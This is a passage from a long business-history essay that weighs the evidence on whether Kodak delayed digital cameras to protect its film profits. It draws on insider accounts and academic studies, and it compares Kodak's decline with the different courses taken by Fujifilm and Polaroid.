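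Vinokurova and Kapoor argue that managers chose hybrids because they believed film and electronics together gave customers more than an electronic camera could. This is convincing for the 1980s, when Canon's system cost more than many cars and its prints were only of newspaper quality. Film use was also still growing. *Missed Moments* (Moon, 2019) reports from Kodak's archives that the company processed 15,000 rolls at the 1980 Winter Olympics and 135,000 at the 1994 Winter Games. These figures cover press photographers rather than families, and the increase may only reflect a larger Kodak service in 1994. But press photographers had the most to gain from fast electronic pictures, and they left most of Kodak's twelve digital booths unused at the 1992 Summer Games, though every booth had a line by 1994.

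Moon still blames Kodak, but for a different reason. George Eastman created the market for snapshots with cheap cameras and advertising instead of waiting for the public to ask for them, and Moon thinks his successors should have tried to do the same for digital pictures. They could hardly have done so with the cameras of 1986, but the criticism is much stronger for the mid-1990s. At the 1996 Olympics, Kodak still filled its digital booths mostly with equipment for scanning and printing pictures taken on film.

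In their earlier draft, Vinokurova and Kapoor concede a good deal to the critics, writing that managers without a clear plan for making money on digital products "sought to postpone the transition" in amateur photography and movies, Kodak's most profitable markets. This amounts to protecting film revenue because digital margins were thin. They cite no document, but their admission is stronger evidence than the same claim from Mui would be, because they otherwise doubt that fear of harming the film business explains Kodak's decline.

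A hybrid product could still make sense even if Kodak wanted to postpone the change to digital. A company that sold no film would also have had reason to make the film-to-television viewer and pursue the basic idea of Photo CD, because almost everyone owned a film camera and film took better pictures. By about 1990, companies with no film to sell were offering desktop scanners for negatives. The same reasoning only partly applies to Advantix. Canon, Minolta and Nikon also backed the new format, but they stood to sell cameras, while only Kodak and Fujifilm would earn money on every roll.

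As late as 1995, owners of digital cameras could not write their pictures directly to a Photo CD. They had to print them and scan the prints. Kodak wanted Photo CD to become the standard way to store pictures, and by then it was selling digital cameras to professionals who would have been natural customers for the discs. A company with no film business would have immediately let them store pictures directly on the discs. Kodak's engineers may have overlooked the problem, since they had designed the system around scanned film. No account shows a manager ordering the restriction.

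The Advantix Preview is harder to justify. It had the electronics to capture a picture and show it immediately, but the owner had to buy film and pay for processing to get a print. The preview image may have been too coarse to print, which would have made film necessary. But by the time the camera appeared, other companies were selling digital cameras that made acceptable prints, and only a company that sold film had much reason to build a camera that still needed film.

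## The 1989 camera that was not sold and the professional cameras that were

In 1989, years before the Advantix Preview, Steve Sasson and a colleague, Robert Hills, built a digital camera at Kodak that looked much like the ones professionals would carry a decade later. It was a single-lens reflex, which uses a mirror to let the photographer see through the lens that takes the picture. The Digital Camera Museum's *Kodak D-5000* lists autofocus, interchangeable lenses, adjustable color balance, memory card slots and a sensor of 1,280 by 1,024 pixels, or 1.3 million. BGR's *The Invention Of Digital Cameras Was Almost Buried At Kodak* puts the figure at 1.2 million.

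A color picture of that size takes up about 3.9 megabytes at three bytes per pixel, which would have been too much for the memory cards of the time. The camera therefore compressed its pictures with JPEG, which discards fine detail the eye barely notices and was not yet an official standard. Tenfold compression would reduce a picture to about 0.4 megabytes.

Sasson told The New York Times, in the interview that Business Insider draws on, that Kodak's marketing department said it could sell the 1989 camera but wouldn't, because that would eat into film sales. He said that "when we built that camera, the argument was over," but that Kodak never really embraced it. His account is the most direct evidence that Kodak held back a digital product to protect film, because it describes both a working camera and the department's reason for not selling it.

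The account also rests on Sasson's memory, about 25 years after the event. He names nobody in marketing, and no account cites a memo. Vinokurova and Kapoor thank him for helping them find documents, but their published history doesn't mention the camera. They may not have had room for it, but they would probably have included a written refusal if they had found one, because their history discusses whether fear of cannibalization explains Kodak's decline.

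Sasson's account needs two corrections. He says the camera "never saw the light of day", but the Digital Camera Museum quotes Jim McGarvey, the lead engineer on Kodak's professional digital cameras, as writing that the company's Federal Systems Division marketed it to government customers. The museum's table lists the camera as not marketed, which probably means Kodak never offered it to the public. The 1989 camera also did not fully meet the objections Sasson faced in 1976. He told PetaPixel that two to three million pixels would have settled them, and the camera had roughly half that.

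### Other people who heard the same reason

Don Strickland, a former Kodak vice president, tells a similar story about a different camera. In *The moment it all went wrong for Kodak* (Usborne, 2012), he said his group developed a consumer digital camera but couldn't get approval to sell it "because of fear of the effects on the film market". In Digital Camera World's *Kodak is by no means the brand it used to be*, he says he hid the camera's development in Japan because people in Rochester would have killed it earlier. In 1992, after the secret came out, 20 top executives called a meeting, where the mood was "really bad". He left for Apple the next year.

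Strickland can't confirm what marketing told Sasson in 1989, but his account makes it much less likely that Sasson invented the motive, because Strickland was far more senior and was talking about his own product. However, Strickland lost the fight and went to work for the company that later sold the camera. Kodak also agreed to manufacture it for Apple, whose customers would use no more film than Kodak's own, so fear for film can't have been the executives' only concern.

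Peter Sucy, who worked in the division that built the 1989 camera, has another explanation for marketing's reluctance. His *Welcome to My Personal History of Digital Imaging* describes a machine his colleagues proposed in 1986 for turning computer graphics into 35-millimeter slides. They planned to charge $2,000 to $3,000, when only one competing machine cost less than $5,000. Sales and marketing turned it down because they expected to sell only a couple a year, even though the machine recorded its pictures on film and every one sold would have increased film sales. Selling film had been more like taking orders, and Sucy eventually concluded that marketing was reluctant to take on anything unfamiliar unless it could sell thousands in the first year.

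He also says that upper management saw new technology as a threat to film, the company's "cash cow", so he is not defending management. But a department that wanted thousands of sales in the first year would probably have rejected Sasson's camera even if it hadn't threatened film.

### What Kodak was already selling

Three years before the 1989 camera, Kodak had built a different sensor, with 1.4 million pixels. Vinokurova and Kapoor quote a consultant at Arthur D. Little who said the sensor took the industry by surprise, because most people had expected such advances to come from Japan. Wilbur Prezzano, a Kodak group vice president, pointed out that it still captured only a fifteenth as much information as a frame of 35-millimeter film.

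Kodak put the sensor on sale almost at once. Videk, a subsidiary Kodak had set up as an internal start-up, built it into a stationary black-and-white camera for laboratories and factories. The camera had a 15-pound power supply and cost between $11,500 and $18,000. It could produce a 4-by-6-inch print about as sharp as one from film. That was sharp enough for a family album and was available by 1987, but the camera cost hundreds of times as much as a family's camera.

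The portable version began with a government contract. McGarvey recalls in *The Electro-Optic Camera* that the customer asked Kodak in 1987 for a camera it could use where a film camera would not attract attention. His small team attached the sensor to the back of a Canon film camera and hid most of the electronics in a shoulder bag, along with a hard drive that had room for 60 pictures. Kodak then built two more rugged cameras to show to other possible customers.

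By March 1989 the same division had a self-contained camera, so Sasson and Hills were not alone that year. Its supporting parts were still costly. According to McGarvey's *The World's First DSLR Cameras*, it ran on two non-rechargeable lithium cells that cost about $30 each. Its memory held 16 pictures at quarter size, or four at full resolution.

Kodak's first digital camera for the open market, the Professional Digital Camera System or DCS, went on sale in May 1991. It had a Nikon F3 body and recorded 1.3 million pixels. Its electronics came from one of the government models, according to McGarvey's *The Kodak Professional Digital Camera System*. The photographer had to carry a separate storage unit on a shoulder strap, and the unit weighed five kilograms, according to IEEE Spectrum. The six models in the series cost $20,000 to $25,000, and Kodak sold 974 of them by 1994. (The Digital Camera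 Museum's *Kodak Professional DCS* gives 987.) At list price, sales came to $19 million to $24 million over four years, or around $5 million to $6 million a year. Ty Govatos, the securities analyst, thought Kodak was losing at least $200 million a year on electronic photography, so the DCS did very little to pay for the research behind it.

### Why a newspaper would pay $20,000

In Nikon Rumors' *Interview with Kodak’s lead engineer on the early Nikon-based Kodak DCS cameras*, McGarvey says Kodak's intended customers were newspaper photographers. The team chose Nikon because it had a solid lead among these photographers in the United States. They could keep their lenses and their habits, and PetaPixel's *Kodak DCS* argues that this familiarity was essential to persuading them that the cameras were worth the price.

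Rough figures suggest that a newspaper could have recovered that price in a few years, but a family could not. Suppose a busy news photographer used 1,000 rolls a year, about 20 a week, and the newspaper paid $5 a roll for film and developing. That comes to $5,000 a year, so a $20,000 camera would pay for itself in four years. A family that took ten rolls a year and paid $15 each for film and prints would spend $150 a year, so the same camera would take 133 years to pay for itself.

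The newspaper also gained time, which it valued more than film. A photographer with a film camera had to develop the roll and scan a picture before sending it to the office. A photographer with the DCS could connect the storage unit to a modem and send the picture over a telephone line. A newspaper could accept a heavy box and moderate resolution if the picture of the winning goal made the morning edition, especially since newsprint hid much of the detail.

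Newspapers bought Kodak's digital cameras despite their faults. Kodak later made about 550 cameras for members of the Associated Press, the news agency. The Digital Camera Museum's *Kodak AP NC2000* reports that the shutters sometimes failed while the cameras kept working, with no warning to the photographer. The Vancouver Sun still bought 20 in 1995 and gave up film. Kodak kept improving its professional line, and in 2002 it introduced a 14-megapixel model at $4,995, when Canon was preparing a 12-megapixel one at $9,000. Kodak is unlikely to have priced it that low if it had been trying to keep professionals on film.

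### What the 1989 camera would have cost

Nobody seems to have recorded what Kodak would have charged for Sasson and Hills's camera. The prices of the Videk and DCS cameras, which used a similar sensor, suggest more than $10,000, though a compact model without a hard drive might have been cheaper to make. Even at $5,000, it would have cost ten times the $500 that, according to Vinokurova and Kapoor, people paid for a video camera. They also report that market researchers already thought the prices of electronic cameras were putting consumers off.

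The remaining possible buyers were newspapers, government agencies and perhaps a few rich enthusiasts. But the camera took lenses with the K-mount, a fitting designed by Pentax, and most American newspaper photographers owned Nikon lenses, which they would have had to replace. Until memory cards held more, they could also have taken only a few pictures before changing cards. The DCS was clumsier, but it suited the people who could afford it. Sasson and Hills's design was closer to an amateur's camera, but very few amateurs could have afforded it.

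Whether the technology was too immature to sell is harder to test for the 1989 camera than for the 1975 prototype, because any company could buy the prototype's chip. By 1989 Kodak had a lead in sensors, and competitors may have stayed out because they had nothing as good. McGarvey writes in his account of the government camera that no other company offered a commercial digital single-lens reflex until Nikon did in 1999. He overlooks at least one, Minolta's RD-175 of 1995, but Kodak still had this market largely to itself for several years. Kodak therefore stayed out of the market in 1989 and 1990 partly by choice.

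### Does the DCS contradict Sasson?

Snopes treats the DCS as evidence that worries about film did not stop Kodak from developing digital cameras. The DCS does show that Kodak was willing to sell a camera that worked without film, but it put very little film revenue at risk. If the same invented photographer paid $4 a roll for film alone, and Kodak had 80% of the business, each photographer who switched would have cost Kodak $3,200 a year in film sales. If all 974 cameras had replaced film cameras, Kodak would have lost about $3.1 million a year, compared with total sales of $5.44 billion as early as 1976.

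A high camera price could also make up for lost film sales. At a gross margin of 70%, Kodak would have lost about $2,240 in film profit per photographer each year, or roughly $9,000 over four years. It would have gained overall if it made more than that on a camera costing at least $20,000. Kodak could not have charged such a price to the tens of millions of families who bought its film.

We can't tell from Kodak's choice of market for the DCS whether it was protecting film. A company that sold digital cameras only where they would take few sales from film would be expected to sell a camera like the DCS, but so would a company with no film business. Canon had aimed its electronic camera at newspapers in 1986 because they were the customers who would pay for speed.

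The calculation makes marketing's reason for refusing the 1989 camera look odd, because at any likely price the camera would have sold in small numbers and done almost no damage to film. If Sasson remembers the conversation correctly, marketing was probably worried about the cheaper cameras that would follow, or about Kodak telling the public that film was on its way out. Either would count as revenue protection. But the camera would have been too expensive for families even with marketing's support, and two years later Kodak was selling professionals a camera with similar resolution. Fear for film can therefore explain at most a delay of about two years in a small market.

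### Waybright's print service

A better case for revenue protection comes from Stephen Waybright, an engineer who worked at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, mostly on electronic and digital imaging. In a comment on Shih's article, he pointed out that Shih had arrived only in 1997. Waybright thinks Kodak squandered its chance at a dominant position before then.

In 1990 he was chief engineer of Image Magic, a system at the Epcot theme park in Florida that made fantasy photographs of visitors. Its remote printing center, at an air-freight company's base in Ohio, could deliver prints anywhere in the continental United States the next day. By 1993 he could see that cameras and data connections would soon be good enough for a public service. He wanted a couple of his programmers to write software that would let owners of Apple computers send their pictures to the center, and later to add picture sharing.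 He says this did not fit Kodak's strategy, which was to grow digital products only where they were "not potentially parasitic to film".

Craig McGowan, a former product manager, says in the same comments that he saw no lack of commitment to digital. But he worked in Shih's division, so his experience doesn't cover the years Waybright describes.

Waybright was writing about his own idea more than 20 years later, and he may be too confident that it would have worked. There were very few customers in 1993. Vinokurova and Kapoor say that Apple sold 80,000 QuickTakes in the camera's first year, eight times the number of digital cameras sold until then, which implies an earlier total of about 10,000. People without a digital camera would have had to scan their photographs or use the files on a Photo CD. Still, Kodak already had the printing center, and a trial would have taken little more than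 the programmers' time. Kodak could also have charged for every print. The 1989 camera's high price makes the refusal to sell it easy to excuse, but this idea had no such obstacle, and a company with no film to protect would have had little reason not to try it.

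## Kodak's consumer digital business and its losses

Kodak started making consumer digital cameras in 1994, about a year after Waybright wanted to start his print service. Within ten years it was selling more of them in the United States than any other company. Its results are the best available guide to what Kodak could have earned by starting earlier.

### From the QuickTake to first place

The first of these cameras was the QuickTake 100, sold under Apple's name. It was the first product of a group Kodak had formed in June 1992 to design and manufacture cameras for other companies to sell. It cost $749, while Kodak's first professional model had cost at least $20,000. Vinokurova and Kapoor report that 80,000 sold in the first year, citing a 1997 interview with Don Strickland, who had left Kodak for Apple. In their 2022 draft, they give only 40,000 and say that Apple was disappointed and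 dropped the line a few years later. Even 80,000 cameras come to about $60 million at the retail price, and Kodak, as the manufacturer, received only part of that.

Also in 1994, Kodak put its digital work into a separate division, Digital and Applied Imaging. George Fisher, the new chief executive, was getting rid of the company's drug and chemical businesses to concentrate on photography. Kodak had paid $5.1 billion for the drug company Sterling in 1988, mostly with borrowed money, and by 1993 it owed $9.5 billion. Fisher later said that only film brought in significant cash, and not enough to fund all three businesses. He hired managers from Apple, IBM and Silicon Graphics for the new division, which was supposed to make a profit, unlike the electronic photography units of the 1980s.

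Kodak's consumer digital cameras took nine years to make money, which they first did in the second half of 2003. Fisher had expected to break even in 1997, but Kodak lost $440 million on digital products that year. Securities analysts later expected them to break even in 2002. In the meantime, Fisher and his finance chief, Harry Kavetas, had tried to sell the whole company, holding talks with Xerox, Intel, Adobe, Hewlett-Packard and Procter & Gamble.

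Kodak was losing money on electronic photography long before it set up the division. In 1992, Govatos estimated the losses at $200 million to $400 million a year during the period of Photo CD's development and the first professional cameras. This is one analyst's figure, and he wrote that most of his colleagues refused to believe it, but the $440 million loss five years later makes it look reasonable.

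Kodak's digital cameras were good. In 1999 Business Week compared the DC240 with models from Fujifilm and Sony and called it the standout for picture quality. Kodak followed its DC models with the EasyShare line, and in 2004 and 2005 the company had the largest share of the American digital camera market.

### Why first place paid so little

Shih, who ran the new division from 1997, blames the standard electronic parts that let almost anyone build a digital camera. Suppliers could make these parts in large volumes because many other products used the same technology. A newcomer could license whatever technology it lacked and hire a contract manufacturer to build the camera.

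Kodak's inventions didn't protect its consumer digital business. The company had developed the color filter array, a pattern of tiny filters that lets a sensor record color, and nearly every color sensor now uses one. But Kodak was never likely to make sensors as cheaply as Sony, which had started making them early for its video cameras.

Electronics companies had the same trouble. Sony's Trinitron had been a leading television until standard flat panels and chips made it easy for others to design a good set. Yukio Shohtoku, a retired Panasonic executive, told Shih that standard parts had turned his company's consumer products into "a commodity". Neither company had a film business, so fear of losing film sales can't explain their difficulties.

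Digital cameras also lacked a consumable. The imaginary family from the previous section spent $150 a year on film and prints, or $600 over four years. With a digital camera, it could reuse the same memory card and look at the pictures on a computer it already owned. Kodak hoped to make up some of the loss by selling prints, but Shih concedes that its managers did not fully see how badly digital photography would hurt printing. As film declined, retailers had less reason to stay loyal to Kodak, and many were just as happy with Fujifilm's paper and chemicals.

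The photography blogger Lewis Collard gives another explanation in *The Kodak myth*. He agrees that Kodak was early and energetic in digital cameras but thinks it had forgotten how to make a good camera of any kind. It had spent decades selling simple cameras to people who would buy film, while Japanese companies developed autofocus and the modern single-lens reflex. Kodak's professional digital cameras combined its electronics with Nikon and Canon bodies, and it lost that market once Nikon could make the electronics too. This explanation is plausible for professional cameras but less so for the family market, where Kodak held first place and still made very little money.

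### Film factories with less film to make

The decline of film cost Kodak more than the sales it lost, because it had to spread the cost of its factories over fewer rolls. If F is the fixed cost of running the factories for a year, Q the number of rolls and v the cost of the materials and other inputs in each roll, then

cost per roll = v + F / Q.

Suppose a roll of film sells for $5, with $0.50 in materials and $1 in fixed costs when the factories are full. These numbers are invented to match Kamal Munir's estimate of a 70% gross margin.

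| Film sold | Fixed cost per roll | Total cost per roll | Gross margin | Gross profit, full volume = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full volume | $1.00 | $1.50 | 70% | 100 |
| Half | $2.00 | $2.50 | 50% | 36 |
| A quarter | $4.00 | $4.50 | 10% | 4 |

In this example, a company that loses three quarters of its sales loses 96% of its gross profit. It could close factories to reduce F, but closing them also costs money.

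Kodak could not easily make film in smaller amounts. It coated film in rolls 60 inches wide, and Shih remembers a year's sales of one type falling below a single production batch. Film expires, so the company couldn't make several years' supply at once. Shorter runs would have used a larger share of time and materials on setup, and smaller machines would have required new investment in a declining product. If Kodak discontinued a type of film, the photographers who used it, especially professionals, switched to digital. Movie film sales covered much of the factories' overhead until theaters changed to digital projection.

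Because of these costs, film sales were worth more to Kodak than their gross margin. In the example, Kodak loses $4.50 for each roll it no longer sells, which is the price minus the cost of materials, because it still has to pay for the factory. Kodak therefore had a strong reason to keep selling film for as long as possible, but it would have faced the same costs even if its competitors alone had sold digital cameras.

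### Patents, printers and phones

In 2003 Kodak merged its consumer digital, professional and consumer film divisions, so the digital division stopped being a separate organization just as its cameras were becoming profitable. Shih recalls that some veterans of the film business had felt entitled to jobs in the digital business or had wanted to control how it sold its products. He doesn't say whether the merger hurt camera sales, but Kodak became the top seller in the United States afterward.

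As film sales fell, Kodak came to depend on charging other camera makers to use its patents. Its annual report for 2010 lists $838 million in revenue from three licensing agreements that year. The trade publication TWICE reported that Kodak's consumer digital group earned $330 million in 2010 on sales of $2.739 billion. Licensing an existing patent costs very little, so if even half of the $838 million belonged to this group, the rest of its business lost money.

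Kodak's consumer digital group earned $35 million in 2009. It earned $380 million in the fourth quarter, mainly because of one patent license, so it had lost $345 million in the first nine months. By then the group was also paying for Kodak's move into printers, so not all of the loss came from cameras.

Kodak turned to inkjet printers in an attempt to find another consumable to sell. In 2000 two analysts at Lehman Brothers urged the company to get fully into the business, because ink was one of the few products with "margins that rival those of film". Kodak made Antonio Perez, a former Hewlett-Packard executive, its chief executive in 2005 and brought out its printers two years later. Printer companies usually sold cheap printers and expensive ink, but under Perez Kodak charged about $50 more than competitors for the printer and half as much for the ink. If a rival's cartridge cost $20,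 a customer had to buy five of Kodak's to make up the printer's higher price.

This strategy made sense for a newcomer trying to take customers from Hewlett-Packard, Canon and Epson, but Kodak gave up much of the profit that had made ink attractive. It also suited only people who printed a lot. Apple introduced the iPhone in the same year. As smartphones improved, Kodak lost camera customers because most people no longer needed a separate camera, and it lost printer customers because people could show each other pictures without printing them.

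Kodak ran short of cash while paying to build up its printer business and shut down film factories, and it filed for bankruptcy on January 19, 2012. It gave up digital cameras, and that September it said it would also stop selling consumer inkjet printers, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kodak cuts consumer inkjet printers, 200 more jobs*.

Kodak had hoped to sell its digital imaging patents for $2.2 billion to $2.6 billion. It got $527 million, according to the *Memorandum of Decision and Order* of the United States Bankruptcy Court, Southern District of New York (2013). The same decision puts the value of the reorganized business at about $498 million. Kodak's shares had been worth more than $26 billion in 1996. Unsecured creditors could expect 4% to 5% of what Kodak owed them, and the judge, Allan Gropper, found no evidence that anything would be left for shareholders.

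### What an earlier start could have earned

Digital cameras alone would probably have earned Kodak very little before the late 1990s. Fewer than a million were sold worldwide in 1997, and even if Kodak had sold all of them, it would have needed to make over $440 more on each to cover that year's loss. In 1999, a monopoly on a million cameras at a profit of $100 each would have earned Kodak $100 million, less than a tenth of its 1976 operating earnings.

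A cheaper or better camera might have created its own demand, as Eastman's did. The QuickTake was a fair attempt at this, but few families bought one. Batteries were a serious problem for early digital cameras, as some models needed ten AA cells that lasted only 70 pictures. Computers also needed more memory and faster processors to handle large picture files. Kodak could have spent more on batteries, but it had little control over how quickly families bought better computers.

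Companies usually enter a market early to be ahead when it grows. Kodak was ahead in the United States in 2004 and 2005, but a few years later its consumer digital group was relying on patent licenses. Starting in 1990 would have meant several more years of losses, and competitors could still have bought the same parts.

Kodak's early research paid off, at least in part, through patent licensing. One of the shareholders' witnesses in the bankruptcy case cited Kodak's own statement that it had received more than $3 billion in licensing revenue. At the rate Govatos estimated, ten years of losses would come to $2 billion to $4 billion, so patents may have recovered much of the early spending, ignoring interest and the later losses. But this revenue came from inventing things early and didn't depend on selling more cameras to families in 1990.

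Sensors might have been a better opportunity than cameras, because phones need them too. Shih thinks Kodak had little hope of competing with Sony, but he joined Kodak eleven years after it built its million-pixel sensor, when Sony already had a long head start. Kodak might have done better if it had put the money it spent on Photo CD and Advantix into manufacturing sensors cheaply. It would still have lacked Sony's video cameras, which gave Sony a large market for its sensors while digital photography was small.

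### The dispute over what went wrong

Shih disputes the claim that Kodak compromised its digital work to protect film. He says the division he ran had no old factories or habits to hold it back, and that it built a leading position in digital cameras. He has an obvious interest in this account. His emphasis on standard parts also suits him, because if the digital camera business was bad for every company, the people who ran it were not to blame. But the sales figures support his main point, that Kodak was not holding digital cameras back from the public while he was there.

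The dispute is about the years before 1997, which Shih can't speak about from experience. Sasson, Strickland and Waybright all describe decisions Kodak made by 1993. Shih's article also gives a reason for protecting film. He writes that pushing customers to switch from film sooner would have required Kodak "to give up billions of dollars in profits" before it had other products to replace them. He thinks this was a sensible reason to wait, and it may have been, but delaying a change to keep existing profits is still revenue protection.

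Vinokurova and Kapoor use much broader evidence. They read Kodak's annual reports from 1958 to 2006, its filings with the securities regulator from 1968 to 2012, and executives' speeches and internal reports. Their 27 interviewees had worked at Kodak for an average of 24 years. Because people remember their own decisions kindly, the researchers checked the interviews against documents from the time. They conclude that neither fear of cannibalization nor rigid routines alone can explain the decline. They put more weight on the high profits managers expected from any new business, uncertainty about when customers would switch, and competition.

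The study is not a fully independent check on Shih, because all the interviewees were insiders, including Shih and Fisher. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because they also included Sasson and Strickland, who have both accused Kodak of putting film first.

I worry more about how Vinokurova and Kapoor chose which decisions to study than about the interviews, and any reader looking for suppressed products would too.

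The 2022 draft uses a timeline of 24 decisions between 1972 and 2007, taken mostly from the letters to shareholders in Kodak's annual reports. Those letters describe products that Kodak launched and was proud of, so a camera that managers refused to sell would be unlikely to appear in them. The researchers also asked interviewees to name other important decisions, but the method is still much better for finding what Kodak did than what it turned down.

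They also count Kodak's continued spending on digital research as evidence against the cannibalization explanation. From the early 1980s, about a third of the research budget went to digital technologies, which is more consistent with a company that wanted to be ready but was in no hurry to sell than with one that wanted nothing to do with them. Research spending alone can't show whether Kodak was waiting for the technology or waiting because film was still profitable.

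Their conclusion is sound as an account of the bankruptcy. Thin margins, the debt from Sterling, expensive factories and the smartphone would have put Kodak in serious trouble even if no manager had ever worried about film sales. But these problems don't explain why Kodak delayed. Managers who turned down a camera in 1989 to protect film were protecting revenue, even if the camera would have lost money. They could not have known how poor the profits would be fifteen years later, so poor profits can't have been their reason for turning it down.

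### What securities analysts paid attention to

Kodak's managers also had to satisfy investors. Mary Benner of the Wharton School studied how securities analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, treated the company's digital products. Her *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change* found that they were more attentive to, and more positive about, strategies that preserved an old technology than strategies that adopted the new one.

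Benner read 814 reports, totaling 8,166 pages, that analysts at five firms wrote about Kodak and Polaroid between 1990 and 2001. According to *Securities Analysts’ Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology* (2010), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, the analysts mentioned the Advanced Photo System 144 times from 1990 to 1996 and Photo CD 38 times. They never mentioned the DCS 100, Kodak's first professional digital camera. When they upgraded Kodak's shares to "buy", they consistently cited film.

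The DCS comparison is a little unfair because the camera brought in perhaps $6 million a year, too little to affect the share price of a company Kodak's size, while the Advanced Photo System cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But newspapers and magazines ran 493 articles on Kodak's new digital products in the same period, so the analysts had many chances to notice them. Benner's companion article, *Financial market reactions following technological discontinuities*, also found that analysts' reports largely did not mention the new technologies.

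Benner's counts show that Kodak's managers had little to gain on Wall Street from a digital camera, at least until it made money. The counts don't show that any manager changed a decision because of an analyst. Govatos, who worked at none of the five firms, did pay attention to Kodak's electronic photography, and complained that it cost too much.

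## How Fujifilm and Polaroid handled the same threat

Fujifilm and Polaroid also depended on film, and both were working on digital imaging by 1981. Polaroid filed for bankruptcy in October 2001, ten years before Kodak. Fujifilm lost most of its film business too, but it is still a large company. All three had a reason to hold digital cameras back, so their different outcomes must come from something else, such as the strength of that reason, their managers' beliefs or the other products they could sell.

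### Fujifilm sold both

Fujifilm began a digital camera project in 1977, two years after Sasson finished his prototype. Shibata, Kodama and Suzuki (2017), in *Managing Ambidextrous Organizations for corporate transformation*, write that the company started with good lenses but no sensors, and paid about 300,000 yen for each CCD. In 1981 it opened a laboratory to develop its own, and it sent five engineers to study semiconductors at Tohoku University. It announced a digital camera with a memory card in 1988 and the next year mass-produced one, the DS-X, which recorded 400,000 pixels, cost 1.3 million yen and sold poorly. A later camera with Fujifilm's own CCD helped the company reach 23% of the world market for digital cameras in 2000.

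Fujifilm kept developing film products while it worked on digital photography. In 1986 it brought out the QuickSnap, a roll of film sold with a lens attached, and sold a million in the first year. It was one of Kodak's partners in the Advanced Photo System, a film format, and was still developing new film cameras in the early 2000s. Hirozo Ueda, who opened the sensor laboratory and later ran the company's research, thought film and digital could coexist.

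Fujifilm's most successful hybrid was the Frontier, a machine introduced in 1996 that photo shops used to print digital pictures on color photographic paper with lasers. A customer who had stopped buying film could still use Fujifilm's paper, and the shops that had sold the company's film kept some of their work. Shibata and his co-authors report that demand for these prints rose quickly because they looked better and lasted longer than prints made at home.

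Fujifilm also had less to lose from a digital camera than Kodak did, at least in the United States. In the first section's formula, D − cF, c is the share of digital customers who would otherwise have bought the company's own film. Kodak's rivals together had at most 18% of American film sales in the 1970s, so most of the film that Fujifilm's digital cameras replaced there would have been Kodak's. If D is a tenth of F, each American digital customer would have cost Fujifilm no more than 0.08F a year, compared with about 0.7F for Kodak. Fujifilm's share was much larger in Japan, but Sony, Canon and Casio were also based there. As Shibata and colleagues point out, competitors would have developed digital cameras whether or not Fujifilm did.

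No account describes Fujifilm refusing to sell a working camera to protect its film sales. This is weak evidence that it never did so, because the researchers interviewed the company's own executives and Fujifilm checked the text of the case study.

### Revenue from outside photography

Film and related products such as developer and paper brought in 54% of Fujifilm's sales and almost 70% of its operating profit, according to Shibata and his co-authors. The publisher of Komori's *Innovating Out of Crisis* gives 60% of sales and up to 70% of profit for the year 2000. The figures may differ because the sources count different products as film, but either way Fujifilm made most of its money from a product that was about to disappear.

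World demand for color film peaked in 2000 according to Shibata, or in 2001 according to PetaPixel's *Why Kodak Died and Fujifilm Thrived*. It fell slowly at first and then by 20% to 30% a year, a rate that halves a market in two to three years. By 2005 demand was half its peak and Fujifilm's film business was losing money. Five more years of decline at 25% a year would have left demand at about 12% of its peak.

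Shigetaka Komori became Fujifilm's chief executive in 2003. His book is the best-known account of what followed, but he is describing his own success, so it needs checking against other accounts. The search for new businesses had begun around 2000, already under his leadership, with a review of the company's technologies that lasted about two years. Staff plotted existing and new technologies against present and future markets, and the company chose six areas for growth: health care, high-performance materials, graphics, optical devices, digital imaging and documents.

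Komori then restructured the film business and reorganized research. One laboratory had worked on film and another on photographic paper, and they shared almost nothing. That arrangement suited a photography company but made it hard to move engineers to anything else. In 2004 Fujifilm put research under a single headquarters and set up corporate laboratories for work that didn't belong to any existing division.

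Fujifilm used its knowledge of film chemistry to develop cosmetics. Collagen keeps skin firm and is also a main ingredient of photographic film. Fujifilm's chemists knew how to prevent damage from oxidation and how to keep very fine particles stable in an emulsion. They searched the company's database of compounds, chose a plant-derived antioxidant called astaxanthin, and asked the film emulsion group to help make its particles small enough to sink into the skin. Yuzo Toda, who led the work, guessed that only 2% or 3% of the company supported it. Fujifilm entered the market in 2006, and sales of its main brand passed 10 billion yen in the fourth year.

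Shibata and his co-authors admit that this was tiny for a company of Fujifilm's size. The larger change was in what Fujifilm calls its information business, which includes medical devices, drugs, printing systems and materials for flat-panel displays as well as cosmetics. It was smaller than the imaging business in the year to March 2004, but by 2015 its sales were about three times those of imaging. This was partly because imaging shrank, but information sales also grew.

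Fujifilm survived mainly by finding revenue outside photography. It was early with digital cameras, but they would not have saved it, because they were hard to sell at a profit and its share of the world digital camera market fell from 23% in 2000 to 8% in 2008. *Countering disruptive technologies and entrants*, another case study of the company, reaches a similar conclusion and recommends moving into adjacent businesses rather than confronting a new technology directly.

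Komori probably gets too much credit for Fujifilm's renewal. The company had sold a digital X-ray system since 1983 and had invested early in digital printing, so it already knew several of the six areas. *Fujifilm’s Business Structure Transformation and Dynamic Capabilities* (Yamada, 2025) dates an important part of the renewal to the 1980s and 1990s, under an earlier president, Onishi.

### Why Kodak's other businesses didn't save it

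Kodak had tried much the same thing. It bought the drug company Sterling twenty years before Fujifilm bought Toyama Chemical, another drug company, and it sold medical equipment until 2007. *Managing Exploration Processes for New Business* (Shibata, Baba and Suzuki, 2018) compares the two companies' patent applications from 1982 to 2012 and finds that their five largest technical fields were the same. It attributes Fujifilm's survival to a consistent plan for new businesses, which Kodak lacked, rather than to its response to digital cameras.

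One of their measures is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which shows how concentrated a company's patents are:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

where each s is one technical field's share of the total. A company with all its patents in one field scores 1, and a lower score means a wider spread. Their published shares for the thirteen largest fields over the whole period give about 0.134 for Fujifilm and 0.140 for Kodak. Over thirty years, then, the two companies spread their research about equally widely. The difference was in the timing. Outside its core fields, Kodak's applications peaked around 1989 in areas such as organic chemistry and again around 2003 in semiconductors and surface technology. Fujifilm's rose in almost every field from 1998 onward.

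In *Managing Exploration Persistency in Ambidextrous Organizations*, Shibata, Baba and Suzuki (2020) attribute Kodak's changes of direction to film. They argue that film brought quick returns, so it drew money and people away from work that would take years to make money. This protects existing revenue without anyone deciding to suppress the newer work. But they infer this from theory, and their main example is doubtful. They say that George Fisher took Kodak back to film in 1993, yet Kodak set up its separate digital division under him and kept it going through years of losses.

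Kodak's heavy debt is a simpler explanation for why it left the drug business. Kodak was also unlucky. Vinokurova and Kapoor say in their 2022 draft that its purchase of Sterling set off a wave of drug company mergers, which made it harder for Kodak to benefit from the size of its research effort.

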